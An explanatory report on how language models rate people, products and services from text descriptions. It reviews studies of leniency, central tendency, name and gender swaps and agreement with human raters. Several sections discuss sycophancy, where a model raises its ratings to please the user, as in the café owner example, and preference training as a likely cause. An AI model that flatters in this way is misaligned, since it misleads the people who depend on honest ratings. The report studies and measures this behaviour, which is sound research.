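# Sycophancy and Bias in Language Models' Ratings of People, Objects and Services

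## What a rating of a description measures

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give numerical ratings based on text. For example, a recruiter can paste in a reference for a job applicant and ask for a score out of 10. A travel company can do the same with hotel reviews, and a shop with product descriptions. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge, but most of their experiments have the model rate the text itself, such as an essay, a summary or a chatbot's answer. When the text is a description, the user cares about the person, object or service described, and the model has only someone's words about it.

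Ratings of descriptions can be too high for everyone, cluster in the middle of the scale, or change with tone and word order when the facts stay the same. Any systematic shift that the described quality does not explain is an evaluative bias. Sycophancy is an evaluative bias in which the rating shifts toward what the person asking seems to want or believe. Measuring such a shift requires some idea of what the right rating would have been, which a request to "rate this" does not specify.

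### Four meanings of "7 out of 10"

Take a short passage about a café:

> The coffee is excellent and the staff remember what regulars drink. There are six tables, the room is cold in winter, and on Saturdays a sandwich takes half an hour.

A user gives a model a passage describing a café, asks for a rating from 0 to 10, and gets a 7. The 7 could be an estimate of the café's described quality, meaning how good it is according to the facts in the passage. It could also be a mark for the writing, a guess at the score the writer would give the café, or a guess at the score most readers would give it after reading the passage. All four might well be near 7 here, so the user cannot tell from the answer alone which one the model produced.

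Two hotel reviews pull them apart. One is a polished complaint: "The bathroom floor was sticky when we arrived and, after two polite requests and a promise from the night manager, stickier when we left." The other is a clumsy rave: "room so clean!! bed good good, shower broke but man fix in ten minute, breakfast have many thing, we go again." Plausible scores, made up for illustration, might look like this:

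| Target | Polished complaint, dirty hotel | Clumsy rave, good hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Described quality | 2 | 9 |
| Quality of the writing | 9 | 2 |
| The writer's own score | 1 | 10 |
| Most readers' score | 3 | 7 |

A model that rates the quality of the writing ranks the hotels in the wrong order. Rating the other three targets produces the same order as each other, with scores that differ by a few points, so these targets are easy to confuse.

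A model asked to rate something from a description may rate the writing instead. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that LLM judges confuse separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. This is avoidable, at least in a purpose-built system. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested one that scores students' short answers to interpersonal dilemmas from 1 to 5 for skills such as collaboration. When each character had a 30% chance of being randomly altered, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98, and it did not fall far until 40%, where the text was close to gibberish. Rewriting the answers from roughly a tenth-grade reading level to below fifth grade lowered the average by about a tenth of a point. Pairing the same answers with questions about a different skill lowered it to 1.69, so the system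 was responding to content. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and their system fits its scores to those of trained human raters, unlike a bare request for a number out of 10.

A writer's own score is hard to estimate from their description because people leave things out. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, used survey answers from 9,977 baseball fans who rated a day at the ballpark from 0 to 10 and then explained their rating in writing. They gave GPT-4.1 only the explanation and asked it to estimate the fan's score. One fan wrote "Everything was great... but parking... $40... rip off" and had given a 10. The model estimated 5 in all three runs. Hong and colleagues, who work for a text-analysis company, argue that the two numbers measure different things. People write about what stood out, while their score also reflects an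 ordinary pleasant afternoon and years of loyalty to the team. That seems right about the fan, but the 5 was still a wrong answer because the prompt asked for the fan's score. The researchers also acknowledge that the model may give negative words too much weight.

Star ratings on review sites, the obvious thing to check a model's ratings against, have the same problem. *Fault of Our Stars* (Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues, 2026) compared stars with the sentiment of the text in 16,156 reviews of Sri Lankan tourist attractions and found a mismatch in 18.6%. The paper's example is a five-star review that reads "Beautiful gardens, but overpriced and overcrowded". A small language model classified the sentiment and matched hand labels on only 83% of test reviews, so many of the mismatches could be classification errors.

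Research on emotion in text has long separated the reader's perspective from the writer's. The corpus *EmoBank* (2022) holds separate ratings from each perspective, and *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019) cites earlier findings that raters agree with one another more when asked about the reader's reaction. But what "most readers" would say depends on which readers are asked. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one model score 1,600 news summaries that two panels of people had already rated. The model's scores correlated at 0.55 with those of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's scores correlated with those of the other four at about 0.62, so they were not rating at random. The panels also followed different procedures (the experts saw one another's scores before a second round), so expertise may not explain the difference.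 In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 older models on 20 datasets and found the opposite: on graded scales, every model agreed better with non-experts. These are mostly judgements of texts, but the same difficulty surely applies to the café, which a student who wants somewhere to work and a critic who wants lunch will score differently.

Described quality is the most useful of the four targets for someone choosing a hotel or an applicant, and this report uses it as the standard for bias. It depends on judgments, such as how much a cold room matters, so no one can simply look it up.

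### How the model arrives at a number

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a numeral. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. When the next token should be a score, nearly all the probability goes to numerals. Suppose that for the café, the model assigns probabilities of 0.2 to 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8.

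The software around the model can use these in several ways. It can take the most likely score, which is 7. It can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the user sees a 7 half the time and an 8 three times in ten. Or it can compute the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1

If some probability falls on tokens that are not scores, the sum has to be divided by the total probability of the score tokens. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes this division.

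The extra tenth matters when the café is compared with a second one, whose probabilities for scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The two cafés tie on their most likely score, 7, but the second has an expected score of 6.9. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on a task where four models from 2024 had to pick which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The expected score did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because it produced fewer ties. Recent work such as *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) still uses the expected score. Where a provider hides the probabilities, a user can ask several times and average the replies. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the mean of five sampled scores tracked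 human ratings better than the most likely score did.

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives a finer rating only if the model spreads probability over several scores. Licht and colleagues found that models' scores cluster on a few numbers. One Llama model, asked to rate how negative a set of campaign advertisements was on a scale from 1 to 9, answered 1 or 8 for most of them. Larger models also tended to put so much probability on one number that the expected score was nearly the same as that number. Asking for reasons first has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that the typical spread of GPT-4o's score probabilities was about 4% of the scale when it explained itself before scoring, compared with 10% when it gave the score straight away.

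Ratings can also be misread by code that looks only at the first token. Many models write numbers digit by digit, so on a scale from 0 to 100 this code will read 85 as 8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a check that caught this error before it affected the results. On a scale from 0 to 10, a 10 can be read as 1, and Licht and colleagues stopped at 9 to avoid this.

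### Order, level and spread

Suppose three cafés have described qualities of 2, 5 and 8, and everyone accepts those numbers. A model rates the cafés 5, 6.5 and 8. In the last column of the table, the user has added the sentence "I own this café" to each request.

| | Described quality | Rating | Rating after "I own this café" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café A | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Café B | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Café C | 8 | 8 | 9 |
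| Average | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

If we ignore the owner, the ratings rank the cafés in the right order and correlate perfectly with the true values, but they average 1.5 points too high. The gap between the worst café and the best is 3 points, half the true gap of 6. The error also varies, from zero for café C to 3 points too high for café A.

Whether this does harm depends on how the scores are used. Someone who wants the best of the three cafés needs only their ranking. But a booking site that hides every café with a score below 5 would hide none of them, even though café A should be hidden.

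Researchers usually validate LLM judges by correlating their ratings with human ones, which cannot detect whether the ratings are uniformly too high or too low. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the average marks of the harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points. The size of that gap is specific to those essays and models, but adding a constant to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged, so correlation would also miss such a shift in ratings of hotels.

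The baseball study shows all three properties. The model's estimates ranked the fans in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.86) but were about one point too low overall. They were also compressed toward the middle of the scale, 1.2 points too high for fans who had given 0 to 2 and 0.76 too low for fans who had given 9 or 10. Some of this compression is unavoidable because estimates can't go below 0 or above 10, but Hong and colleagues also found it in the middle of the scale, where fans had given 7.4 on average when the model answered 6.

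If some true scores are available, rescaling can correct the level and spread of the ratings, but not a wrong order. For the three cafés, doubling each rating and subtracting 8 recovers the true scores of 2, 5 and 8. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tests a similar correction that matches the mean and standard deviation of a judge's scores to those of human scores on a small set of conversations.

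### Habits of the rater and the wishes of the user

Psychologists and examiners had named most of these errors long before language models existed. Sunkavalli traces them to a century of measurement research on human raters, who can agree on which essays are better but still differ in how harshly they mark.

Leniency means that ratings are too high on average, whoever is asking, like the 1.5 extra points in the café example. Central tendency means that ratings cluster around the middle of the scale. If the model had rated the three cafés 3.5, 5 and 6.5, the average would have been right but the spread would have been halved. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found models avoiding the extremes in this way. A halo effect occurs when a general impression or a single trait changes the scores for unrelated traits, as when friendly staff raise a café's score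 for cleanliness. It can occur only when each item gets more than one score.

These habits differ from sycophancy because they don't depend on who is asking. When the user says "I own this café", the ratings rise from 5, 6.5 and 8 to 6, 7.5 and 9, and only that added point is sycophancy. Café A's rating is now 4 points above its described quality, but 3 of those points were there before the user mentioned owning it. Someone who saw only the final 6 might attribute all 4 points to flattery.

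This definition of sycophancy is narrower than some. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition, a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. That definition works for questions with a right answer, but a café rating rarely has one, so sycophancy has to be measured by comparing two ratings with each other. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found 44 on models giving way over checkable claims. Only 12 were on open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, which includes inflated ratings. The 106 experts they surveyed reliably counted flattery as sycophancy but did not reliably count softened criticism. Like most of the field, Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in models' outputs and assume nothing about motive.

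A likely source of the pattern is preference training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to give each answer a numerical reward, and further training pushes the assistant toward high-reward answers while limiting how far it changes. If the people comparing answers prefer agreement, agreeing answers get higher rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a little of this training increases agreement with users' false beliefs whenever agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Their theorem covers false beliefs, so applying it to ratings requires the further assumption that higher ratings also earn more reward, which is plausible because café owners would rather see a 9 than an 8.

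### Changing one feature at a time

The table of cafés shows the basic test for any of these biases, which is to change one feature of the request, keep the facts about the café the same, and compare the ratings. The feature might be the order of the sentences, the tone, a label naming the source, or a remark about the user. Anything that can change without affecting the described quality is a surface feature, and a rating that changes with it is biased.

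A single pair of ratings is weak evidence of sycophancy. With the probabilities from earlier (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3), two random draws for the same café differ 62% of the time, and the second is higher than the first 31% of the time. An experimenter who asks once without the owner's sentence and once with it would therefore wrongly report sycophancy in almost a third of cases where there is none. Comparing expected scores, or averages over many draws, removes most of this noise.

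It also helps to test the model with a user who presumably hopes for a low score, such as one who says "I own the café across the street." A sycophantic model should lower its rating. If the rating rises again, the model may be responding to any mention of ownership.

Rewording a description without changing the facts it states is harder than it sounds. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and had three people check the results. Some edits only added phrases like "as is well known", but in the first batch, a majority of the checkers judged that about two thirds of these padded claims asserted something different from the originals. Adding "popular with locals" to a café description would also change what it asserts.

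Testing for steadiness is not enough, because a model that answers 7 to everything will pass. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) therefore splits resistance to sycophancy into two requirements: the answer should stay the same under pressure from the user, and it should change when the evidence does. If an owner adds that two new cooks have ended the Saturday wait, that is a new fact, and the rating should rise.

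Chen and colleagues measured both halves for seven judges that decided whether a claim went further than its evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when only the surface changed, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit made the claim overreach. The low figure may overstate the problem, because the researchers used a cut-off to convert graded scores into verdicts, and a score that moved without crossing it counted as no change. The edits were also subtle, such as deleting a "may". For the café, the matching test would be to change the half-hour wait to two hours and check whether the rating drops below 7.

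## How closely ratings follow the quality described

To test whether ratings follow the quality described, researchers need descriptions whose order of quality is known in advance, which they can write themselves. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) wrote such descriptions of people for *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, which provides the strongest evidence so far that ratings of descriptions follow their content.

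### Twelve fictional students

Social attraction is psychologists' term for how likable someone seems and whether they would make a good friend. Mahmud and colleagues picked ten traits that affect it, including warmth, reciprocity, entitlement and emotional volatility, and combined them into profiles of 12 undergraduates. Four students were socially attractive, with strong positive traits and at most mild flaws, such as avoiding conflict. Four were mixed, and four were socially unattractive, with traits such as contempt for others or open aggression in relationships. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the profiles and the researchers revised them.

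Then 34 other models rated each student on a standard questionnaire. It has five statements, each answered from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a student's score is the average of the five answers. Each model rated all the students three times, with a separate request for every profile.

The attractive students averaged 6.16, the mixed ones 4.70 and the unattractive ones 2.93. All 34 models put the three tiers in that order. Repeat runs gave nearly identical scores. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated scores match exactly, averaged .965. The models also largely agreed on how to rank the individual students. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was .948.

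In one exception to the tier order, Courtney Briggs, whom the researchers had designed as unattractive, scored higher on average than Aaron Kowalski, whom they had designed as mixed. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that Courtney's humor and social ease made up for some of the bad traits, but this is a guess because they didn't vary those cues separately. It is also unclear whether the models made a mistake, since funny people with serious flaws do attract friends, and the researchers based the tiers on theory rather than on anyone's experience of Courtney.

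The models agreed much less on the scores themselves. Their average scores across all 12 students ranged from 3.87 to 5.09, a difference of 1.22 points, which is nearly as large as the gap between the attractive and mixed tiers. Some models also spread their scores far more widely than others, with standard deviations ranging from 1.10 to 2.41. So a 4.5 from one model can mean something quite different from a 4.5 from another, even if both rank the students identically.

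### Swapping names and pronouns

For a second study, the researchers shortened the profiles of six of the students, two from each tier, and rewrote them to describe employees of an AI start-up. They then copied each profile, changing only the name and pronouns, so that Dominic Reyes became Dominique. Fourteen models gave the original profiles an average rating of 4.22 and the copies 4.21. Another profile, of Alex Wilson, scored 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they". None of these differences was statistically significant.

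This is decent evidence that the models, taken together, don't favor men or women when a profile describes a person's character in detail. It applies less well to a two-line reference, where the reader has little information and a name might have more influence. The test also averages over 14 models, so opposite biases in different models could cancel out. It concerns friendship, and Mahmud and colleagues cite earlier work by An and colleagues (2024) in which models' hiring decisions did change with names associated with gender, race and ethnicity. They warn against taking their result to mean that models are free of gender bias.

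### The same profiles rated by people

Next, 198 people rated the six employees on the same questionnaire. About half saw the original names and half the swapped ones. Both groups put the tiers in the same order as the models. The averages for the swapped version were:

| Tier | People | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 5.57 | 6.23 | +0.66 |
| Mixed | 4.31 | 4.18 | −0.13 |
| Unattractive | 2.79 | 2.22 | −0.57 |

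With the original names, the models scored the attractive profiles 0.49 higher than people did and the unattractive ones 0.49 lower. The differences for the mixed profiles in both versions could be due to chance.

The models' ratings are therefore more spread out than those of human raters. In the table, the models' top and bottom tiers are 4.0 points apart, compared with 2.8 for human raters. Nobody knows how many points should separate a kind colleague from a contemptuous one, so the wider gap doesn't show that the models exaggerate. Some human raters may also have answered carelessly, which would pull their averages toward the middle. Still, using a model's scores in place of human ones would probably make good people look better and bad people look worse.

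People and models also ranked one employee differently. People preferred Theo, who shows little warmth and is not always available, to Priya, while the models preferred Priya. The same disagreement appeared with a different group of people when Theo was changed to Thea and Priya to Arjun, so it is probably more than noise.

### Predicting baseball fans' scores

In the baseball study described earlier, GPT-4.1 estimated fans' scores from explanations the fans wrote themselves. These explanations are messier than the student profiles, and each comes with the fan's actual score to check against. Hong and colleagues found that 67% of the estimates were within one point of the fan's score and 36% matched it exactly. Three separate runs gave nearly the same results.

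The estimates were about one point too low on average, but the error varied with the fan's own rating. Among fans who had given a 9 or 10, 83% of estimates were within a point. Among those who had given a 7 or 8, only 54% were, and the average estimate was 1.64 points too low. Many of these fans had enjoyed the day and then written about what went wrong.

The gap between the fans' scores and the model's estimates is unlikely to come from fans forgetting things or writing long after they gave the score. Fans chose a number and then immediately read "Please tell us why you selected that number." Even so, one fan who gave a 10 wrote about being turned away after a two-hour wait for a promotional jersey, and the model estimated 3. Another wrote, "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2", and the model estimated 2.

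Hong and colleagues base their view that comments and scores measure different things on work by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, who found that an open question prompts people to recall specific incidents, while a rating scale prompts them to judge the whole. If that is right, even the most skilled reader could not recover the fan's score from the comment alone. A model that gives the jersey story a 3 may be rating the described events correctly and still miss the fan's score by seven points.

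The researchers acknowledged that the model may also count complaints too heavily, perhaps because harsh reviews in its training data usually came with low scores. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) tried to separate the two causes in a follow-up, *The signal is the ceiling*. They told GPT-4.1 to look first for an overall verdict, then weigh good points against bad, and not to lower the score for isolated complaints. The average shortfall shrank from 0.96 points to 0.83. The newer GPT-5.2, given the same instructions, fell 1.09 points short. They conclude that better instructions can correct the model's negativity, and that the rest of the gap comes from information missing from the text.

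The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. One set of instructions removed about an eighth of the shortfall, which doesn't show that other instructions would fail to remove more. The low estimates also have a simple explanation that has little to do with reading, which is that the model didn't know that about half of these fans gave a 9 or 10. Someone with years of experience with fan surveys would probably guess an 8 from the same mild complaint, because fans tend to give high scores. Hong and colleagues recommend a lookup table that converts each estimate into the average score of fans who received it. This would correct the average, but a forgiving fan and an angry one who wrote the same words would still get the same score.

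The most useful missing experiment would have people read the comments and estimate the scores. If their estimates were also a point too low, the likely cause would be the comments; otherwise, it would be the model. Hong and colleagues expect people to fall short too, and cite a 2021 study by Glazier, Boydstun and Feezell in which trained coders often classified survey answers differently from the people who wrote them. That study offers some support, but it concerns categories rather than scores.

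Tourist reviews cast some doubt on the idea that people always write more negatively than they score. Abaiyan and colleagues compared stars with text and found that the stars were more positive in about 53% of the mismatches and less positive in about 47%. The most common mismatch was a warm review with only three stars. In the baseball follow-up, 86% of the errors of two points or more were too low. The comparison is rough, because the two studies measured the text differently and Abaiyan and colleagues used a fairly weak classifier. Still, if people generally left out the good parts when writing about their experiences, the tourist reviews should have shown it more clearly. Perhaps team loyalty makes baseball fans unusual, or perhaps the model's negativity explains more of the gap than Hong and colleagues think.

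Language models can probably tell how positive or negative a piece of language is. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave five models words and pictures that large groups of people had already rated. GPT-4o's ratings of pleasantness correlated with people's at .90 for the words and .89 for one set of pictures. Its ratings of arousal, meaning how exciting or calming something is, matched less well (.79 for the words). The models' answers also varied less between runs than people's did between individuals.

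These results support only the narrow claim that models recognize positive and negative content about as people do. Rating the word "respectful" for happiness is very different from deciding how much a rude parking attendant should count against a good game. Some of the human ratings may also have been in the models' training data, since one of the word lists dates from 1999, and Ogg and colleagues don't test for this. That makes it less certain that current models do at least as well, which the age of the tested models would normally suggest.

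For a company that has comments but no scores, the direction of the model's errors matters more than their average size. In the follow-up, when the model placed a fan in the happiest group, the fan's score matched about 95% of the time. When it flagged a fan as having had a bad day, the score matched only 55% to 57% of the time. Whether the other flags were false alarms depends on what the company wants to learn, since a contented fan's complaint is still worth reading if the goal is to find broken turnstiles and rude staff.

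### Products and hotels

No one seems to have run an equivalent of the student study for products or services, in which reviews describe known levels of quality and both models and people rate the product or service described. Several studies have used part of this design.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) contains the closest controlled test of product descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described five versions of each of 100 products, such as a chef's knife, in ascending order of quality. The five descriptions covered the same attributes, differed in length by only a few words, and named no brands. GPT-5.4 then scored each one from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at .96 with Claude's, and the researchers checked a tenth of them by hand to confirm that better descriptions got higher scores.

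The descriptions match in length and attributes, so GPT-5.4 can't have been giving higher scores to longer texts or longer lists of features, which is an improvement on the student profiles. But Sun and colleagues needed the scores only to set up a purchasing experiment, and no shoppers rated the descriptions. One language model wrote the five quality levels and another recognized them, which could happen even if both models' standards for a good knife differed slightly from shoppers' standards. In the purchasing experiment, doubling the ratio of the premium product's quality score to the standard product's made models 44 percentage points more likely to choose the premium product.

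Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) studied purchase intent rather than quality in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They had results from 57 surveys on planned personal care products, with 9,300 responses in all. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to play consumers with a given age, income and other traits, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each product. The models nearly always answered 3, whereas people had mostly answered 4 or 5.

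Yet the models' average scores ranked the products fairly well, because the models occasionally gave a 2 or a 4. Maier and colleagues, some of whom work for Colgate-Palmolive, report that the correlation with human averages was about 80% of the maximum possible. They estimated that maximum by splitting the human panels in half and correlating one half with the other. The products were nearly tied, with human averages mostly between 3.9 and 4.1, so even a second panel of people would not reproduce the first panel's order exactly.

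Another of their experiments produced the reverse. This time Gemini answered in words, and software turned the answers into scores by comparing them with example sentences for each point on the scale. When the researchers left out the consumer's age, income and other details, the scores matched the human ones almost perfectly in average and spread, but their correlation with the human scores fell from 92% of the possible maximum to 50%. A company that checked only the average and spread would have picked the version that was worse at telling the products apart.

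Hotel studies mostly look at which hotel a model chooses. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels, each listed with a price, a star rating, a guest score and other details. Five small or older models picked the first hotel almost regardless of what the listings contained. Most of the others responded to price and quality, and the more capable ones did so more consistently. The implied value of one extra point of guest score ranged from $68 to $1,071 a night, depending on the model. In a similar experiment with 12 models, *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) found that a top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by 31.6 percentage points.

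These experiments show that most models use the information in a listing. But the guest score is already a rating, so a model that prefers an 8.9 to an 8.1 only has to compare two numbers. That is much easier than reading that the shower broke and a man fixed it in ten minutes, and deciding how that should affect a rating of 8.

### From agreement on order to a measure of quality

Models agree with one another, and with people, about which students are attractive. How strongly this suggests that the ratings measure the quality described depends on how hard the ranking was and what else the raters had in common.

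The student ranking was easy. A panel of 34 raters who could tell which tier each of the 12 students belonged to, but guessed at random within each tier, would still reach a Kendall's W of about .90. The models reached .948, so they also agreed on some of the distinctions within tiers, but most of their agreement comes from telling warm people from contemptuous ones.

The same calculation casts more doubt on the comparison with people, which used only six profiles. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. With six items, the denominator is 210, and swapping two neighbors adds 2 to D. If people and a rater both respect the three tiers of two profiles, but the rater guesses the order within each tier, the rater will swap half of the three pairs on average. D then averages 3, and the correlation averages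 1 − 18/210, or about .91. The rank correlations between models and people were .886 with the original names and .943 with the swapped ones, so this comparison gives no evidence that models and people agree on anything finer than the tiers.

Models and people agree less when the texts weren't designed to differ. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, collected 1,103 ideas from ordinary participants, such as ways to save water. Three trained judges and six models rated how creative each idea was. The models' average rating correlated with the judges' at .50, compared with .98 for the six employee profiles. Creativity may be harder to judge than likability, and most of the six models were small, cheap ones, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the clarity of the texts. But .50 is probably a better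 guide than .98 to how closely models and people agree on descriptions that weren't written for an experiment.

The 34 models are also not independent. They learned from overlapping collections of text, so their agreement may come from shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions with right answers, given that both are wrong. This happened more often among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If that carries over to ratings, using better models would not make their agreement more informative.

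*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of automatic judge and found that the two types agreed with each other more than with human labels. The researchers list several possible explanations, including shared training, overly literal reading and a tendency to avoid top marks, but say that their data can't distinguish between them.

The baseball follow-up shows that models can agree on a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 with the original instructions, GPT-4.1 with the improved ones and GPT-5.2 were within one point of each other on at least 99% of the comments, but all three were about a point below the fans on average. Someone who had only the three sets of estimates would have had good reason to trust them. Checking the answers for contradictions wouldn't have helped either, because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*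 (2026) points out, a shared error that is internally consistent produces none.

Agreement with people is better evidence, because people didn't learn about friendship by predicting text. But a model that agrees with people can still be biased, including in ways that people share. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared models' scores for 504 machine learning papers with those of human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the reviewers' average than a typical reviewer did, but the researchers caution that this doesn't rule out a bias toward certain kinds of language. Part of the reason is that a model that gives every paper a moderate score will often be close to the average of several reviewers, even if the writing style biases its scores.

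In the student profiles, favorable facts probably come with favorable wording. A paragraph about a generous, self-aware person contains pleasant words that one about a contemptuous person lacks. A crude program that subtracted unpleasant words from pleasant ones might also get the three tiers right, and it would give the same ratings on every run. To rule out that a model is doing something similar, someone would have to test it on a fond, funny account of a person who cheats their friends and a dull, grudging account of someone who drives a neighbor to hospital every week. Job applications of known quality, covered in the next section, are a step toward such a test, and descriptions that mix praise and criticism make the problem harder still. The evidence so far supports trusting a model to tell a very good description from a very bad one, but it is much thinner for distinguishing a café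 that deserves a 6 from one that deserves a 7.

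## Leniency and crowding at the middle of the scale

Managers who rate their staff from 1 to 5 give most employees a 3 or a 4 and rarely give anyone a 1 or a 2. Studies of firms have found this pattern for decades. It combines leniency and central tendency, both defined earlier. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tests whether a language model rates in the same way. In its three studies, GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rated chief executives, job applications and online workers. The right rating is clearer in some of these studies than in others.

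### Chief executives rated by name

There is no objective standard for rating chief executives. The model rated how those of the S&P 500 companies, a group of large US-listed firms, had performed in 2024. Each request gave only the names of the executive and the company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. On a scale from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"), about 60% of the executives got a 3 ("Meets Expectations"), and the average was 3.41.

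That average might be fair, since nobody has defined what counts as meeting expectations. Rilke and Sliwka therefore told the model to give a 1 to executives in the worst 20% of the group, a 2 to those in the next 20%, and so on up to 5. Correct ratings would put about 100 executives in each category and average 3. The model rated one of the 501 executives (0.2%) a 1 and 3.4% of them a 2, and the average rose to 3.57.

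The model was clearly lenient here, but it was rating reputations. It might give a lower score to a passage describing an executive's failures than to the executive's name alone.

### Job applications of known quality

The job applications are closer to what recruiters paste into a chatbot. GPT-5-mini wrote 540 of them, each under 200 words, for three entry-level jobs, including junior business analyst. For each application, the researchers drew a quality level at random, from 1 (the bottom 20%) to 5 (the top 20%), and told the model to write to that level. A separate instance of the model then rated the application without being given the level.

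One bottom-level applicant "used Excel a bit and made some reports" and is punctual and willing to work long hours. A top-level applicant graduated in the top 10% of the class and improved forecasts by up to 15%. The weak application contains few unpleasant words, so a program that only counted pleasant and unpleasant words would be unlikely to give it a low score. But it is also one long run-on sentence, so writing quality still varies with applicant quality.

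Rilke and Sliwka fitted a straight line to the ratings. For applications rated one at a time with the verbal labels, it is:

rating = 1.536 + 0.726 × quality level

A bottom-level application should therefore score 1.536 + 0.726, or about 2.3. In groups of five, the line is 0.265 lower.

| Quality level | Predicted rating, one at a time | Predicted rating, in groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 2.00 |
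| 2 | 2.99 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 3.71 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 4.18 |
| 5 | 5.17 | 4.90 |

The line is only an approximation, since it gives 5.17 on a scale that stops at 5. But the worst items gain the most, as in the invented café ratings earlier in this report, so a recruiter who rejects everyone rated below 2 would reject hardly anyone.

Two things could make the model look more lenient than it is. First, "Bottom 20%" and "Unsatisfactory" don't mean the same thing, and a dull but honest application might deserve a 2, "Needs Improvement". The scale based on fifths removes this problem because its categories match the levels the researchers assigned. On that scale, a bottom-level application still has a predicted score of 2.05, and the average over all five levels is 3.68 when it should be 3. Second, the model may have failed to write applications as bad as the researchers asked for. If so, some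 of the error came from how it wrote the applications, and human readers might also have given them more than a 1. Rilke and Sliwka did not have people rate them.

### Rating several at once

People give more varied and more accurate ratings when they compare several employees than when they rate each one alone. Rilke and Sliwka tested this remedy on language models by putting three or five executives, or three or five applications, into one request. The ratings spread out more in both studies, but the averages moved in opposite directions. With verbal labels and groups of five, the average rose by 0.21 points for the executives and fell by 0.27 for the applications.

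The proposed explanation is that comparison spreads ratings into parts of the scale the model had seldom used. Most executives had a 3 when rated alone. When the model compared them side by side, it gave them more varied ratings, and because it still avoided 1 and 2, most of the ratings that changed went up. The applications already had 4s and 5s, so their ratings could spread out only if some went down.

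This explanation fits both results, but Rilke and Sliwka proposed it after seeing them, and the studies also differ in what the model could compare. It could read about weaknesses in the five applications, but when given only five names it had to rely on what it recalled. If it mostly recalls praise for famous executives, comparing them will mostly turn up reasons to give higher marks. Having the model rate written accounts of each executive's year, first alone and then in groups, would help to settle this. If the average rating fell in groups, the information would matter more than the starting point.

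Groups of five raised the executives' average rating by 0.11, although it was already more than half a point too high on the scale based on fifths. This doesn't fit Rilke and Sliwka's account, which also describes grouping as correcting whichever bias dominates. Only 0.8% of the executives, four people, got a 1.

For the applications, grouping did help. With groups of five and the scale based on fifths, about 20% of applications landed in each category, as they should. However, a model can achieve this by ranking the five applications in each group and giving each score once. This shortcut would often produce wrong scores, because fewer than 4% of random groups contain exactly one application from each level. Even with perfect ranking, it would miss the true level by about 0.59 points on average. The model's average error was slightly lower, at about 0.53 points, down from 0.68 when it rated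 applications alone. The even distribution of scores therefore did not mean that individual applications were scored accurately.

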